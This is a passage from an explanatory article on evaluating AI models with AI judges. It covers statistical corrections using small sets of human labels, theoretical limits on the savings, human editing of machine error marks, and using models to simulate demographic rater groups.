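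The results don't show that the models were wrong, either, because two people who agree this little don't provide a reliable standard to compare a model with. Mao attributes the disagreement to the four categories, which the raters interpreted differently. The choice of raters may also have contributed. The professional "rater" was a hired annotation team, and the other was a non-expert who had helped build one of the systems under test and agreed poorly with everybody. The 0.17 comes from only one pair of human raters, so it is a weak estimate of how much careful readers would agree.

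Comparisons between systems were more robust than the labels. Mao used three model judges to check four conclusions about which system did better. No judge reversed any of them, although in some cases a judge found no difference. Mao also tested the judge without human raters, by giving it papers that belonged to a different question. It reported relevant follow-up work for 20% of the questions, compared with 74% when it had the right papers, so its answers weren't random, but it reported relevant work too often.

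### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

An AI judge that is usually right can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets them right plus 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the judge marks X wrong on those 5 and Y wrong on those 15, so X scores 95 and Y scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal happens whenever every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others.

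Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to remove such errors. The judge rates many items, and people rate a random sample from the same source, which the judge rates as well. The estimate is:

corrected score = judge's average on the many items + average of (human − judge) on the few

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers by chatbot A. On another 200 answers, people approve 66% and the judge approves 78%. The judge's approval rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected rate for chatbot A is 68%.

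The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. A good judge also makes the estimate more precise, because the difference between human and judge then varies less from item to item than the human labels do. In an improved version of the method, analysts give less weight to a judge that tracks people poorly. With unlimited judged items, the human labels then do the work of this many times their number:

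gain = 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. If r is 0.7 and the judge rates an unlimited number of items, the gain is 1 / (1 − 0.49), or 1.96, so 200 human labels give the same precision as about 390 would without the judge. The margin of error on a 66% approval rate falls from 6.6 points to 4.7. If the judge rates only 1,000 items besides the 200, the labels are equivalent to about 340. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 267, even with unlimited judged items.

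The method corrects the judge's ratings towards those of the people who supplied the labels. If those people don't resemble the tool's users, the result will be a precise estimate of the wrong group's opinion. If paid raters secretly consult a chatbot, their labels may repeat the judge's errors and make its bias look smaller than it is. Researchers also have to estimate the correction separately for each model under test, since a judge may rate one too high and another too low.

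### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also prove that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A team can then at best halve the number of human labels it needs, however many items the judge rates. A company testing its newest model is usually in this situation, because any available judge is probably weaker.

The limit has several conditions:

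- Each answer is simply right or wrong, or wins or loses. (A version also covers judges that give probabilities.)
- The items for human labelling are a simple random sample.
- The judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test succeeds.
- Judging is about as hard as doing the task.

The last condition often fails. Checking whether a program passes its tests, for example, is easier than writing it. A judge can then save more, as it can when the model under test is weaker. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as that model, the limit rises from two to four. In experiments with exam questions and MT-Bench, the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged much weaker ones, and in one other case where letting the judge express uncertainty pushed it slightly above two. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues cite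 rarely found gains above 1.5. The models in all these experiments are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

In comparisons of two chatbots, a judge can agree with people more often than either chatbot wins, so the limit of two doesn't strictly apply. The gain is still modest unless agreement is very high.

| Judge's agreement with human choices | Correlation | 200 human labels do the work of |
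|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.41 | 241 |
| 85% | 0.69 | 384 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 541 |

The first row uses the rate at which two professionals agreed in GDPval. When people disagree that much, an AI judge that agrees with a person as often as another person does reduces the number of human labels needed by only about a sixth.

A high agreement rate can also be misleading when nearly all labels are the same. If people call 90% of answers safe, a judge that calls a random 90% safe will agree with them on 82% of answers by chance. Its correlation with their ratings is zero, however, so it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Teams should therefore report a judge's correlation with human ratings as well as its agreement rate.

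### People who edit a machine's marks

A model can draft ratings for people to correct instead of replacing the raters. Slator, a translation industry news site, describes a Google study from October 2025 in which professional translators looked for errors in translations. Some started with unmarked translations, while others started with errors already marked by themselves, another person or software, and then added, deleted or changed marks.

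On a second pass, translators found errors that had been missed on the first, even when they reviewed their own work. They changed the software's marks the most. Translators who started from good machine marks produced better ratings than those who started from nothing, with no more human labour. Raters also agreed more with each other after a second pass, but this is weaker evidence. Two people who start from the same marks and change little will agree whether or not the marks are right.

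The researchers tested for this by planting false marks. Most raters found and deleted them, but a minority kept about 80%. If the software wrongly marked ten passages in a translation, a rater from this minority would leave about eight of those marks in place, making the translation look much worse than it is. Average performance doesn't reveal which raters do this, so a team that uses machine marks should plant some false ones in every rater's work and retrain or replace those who keep them.

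Edited ratings are also unsuitable as the human labels in prediction-powered inference, which relies on measuring how far people's ratings differ from the judge's. If the judge scores 12 points too high and people accept half of its mistakes, the measured difference is only 6 points, and half the bias remains in the final result. At least some raters have to work from text that doesn't show the judge's ratings.

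The study covered professional translators, news articles and two good marking systems. Less experienced raters may trust the marks more, and weaker marking systems would give raters more to correct.

### Models told to answer as a group

Some teams tell a model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex or ethnicity, to try to simulate raters they can't afford to recruit. The evidence that this works is thin. Hu and Collier found that raters' backgrounds explain little of their answers, and that giving models those backgrounds only modestly improved predictions of individual ratings. A simulation could still get a group's average right, but if 70% of a group find a reply offensive and the model always gives the group's most likely answer, 100% of the simulated members will find it offensive. Another reason for caution is that simulated patients failed to predict how real people used medical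 chatbots.

Omar and colleagues ran a related test on the DICES safety conversations, without telling the models to answer as members of any group. Four models passed when compared with all the raters together. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender or ethnicity, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed when compared with the Latino raters.

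The three failures don't prove that these models misrepresent Latino opinion, because a model can also fail when the data are too few or too noisy to show that it is good enough. DICES had only 22 Latino raters, and agreement among all the raters was 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend the test. But the results do show that a model can pass with the full pool of raters and still fail with one group. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters who held different views, a model that matched only the larger group's views usually passed.

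For teams that care about the range of opinion, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it makes the ratings agree more than human ratings do. This version still requires ratings from real members of the group. The researchers found that about 100 items, with at least three human ratings each, are often enough. If the team can find the raters, 300 ratings at 30 cents each cost $90 per group before fees.
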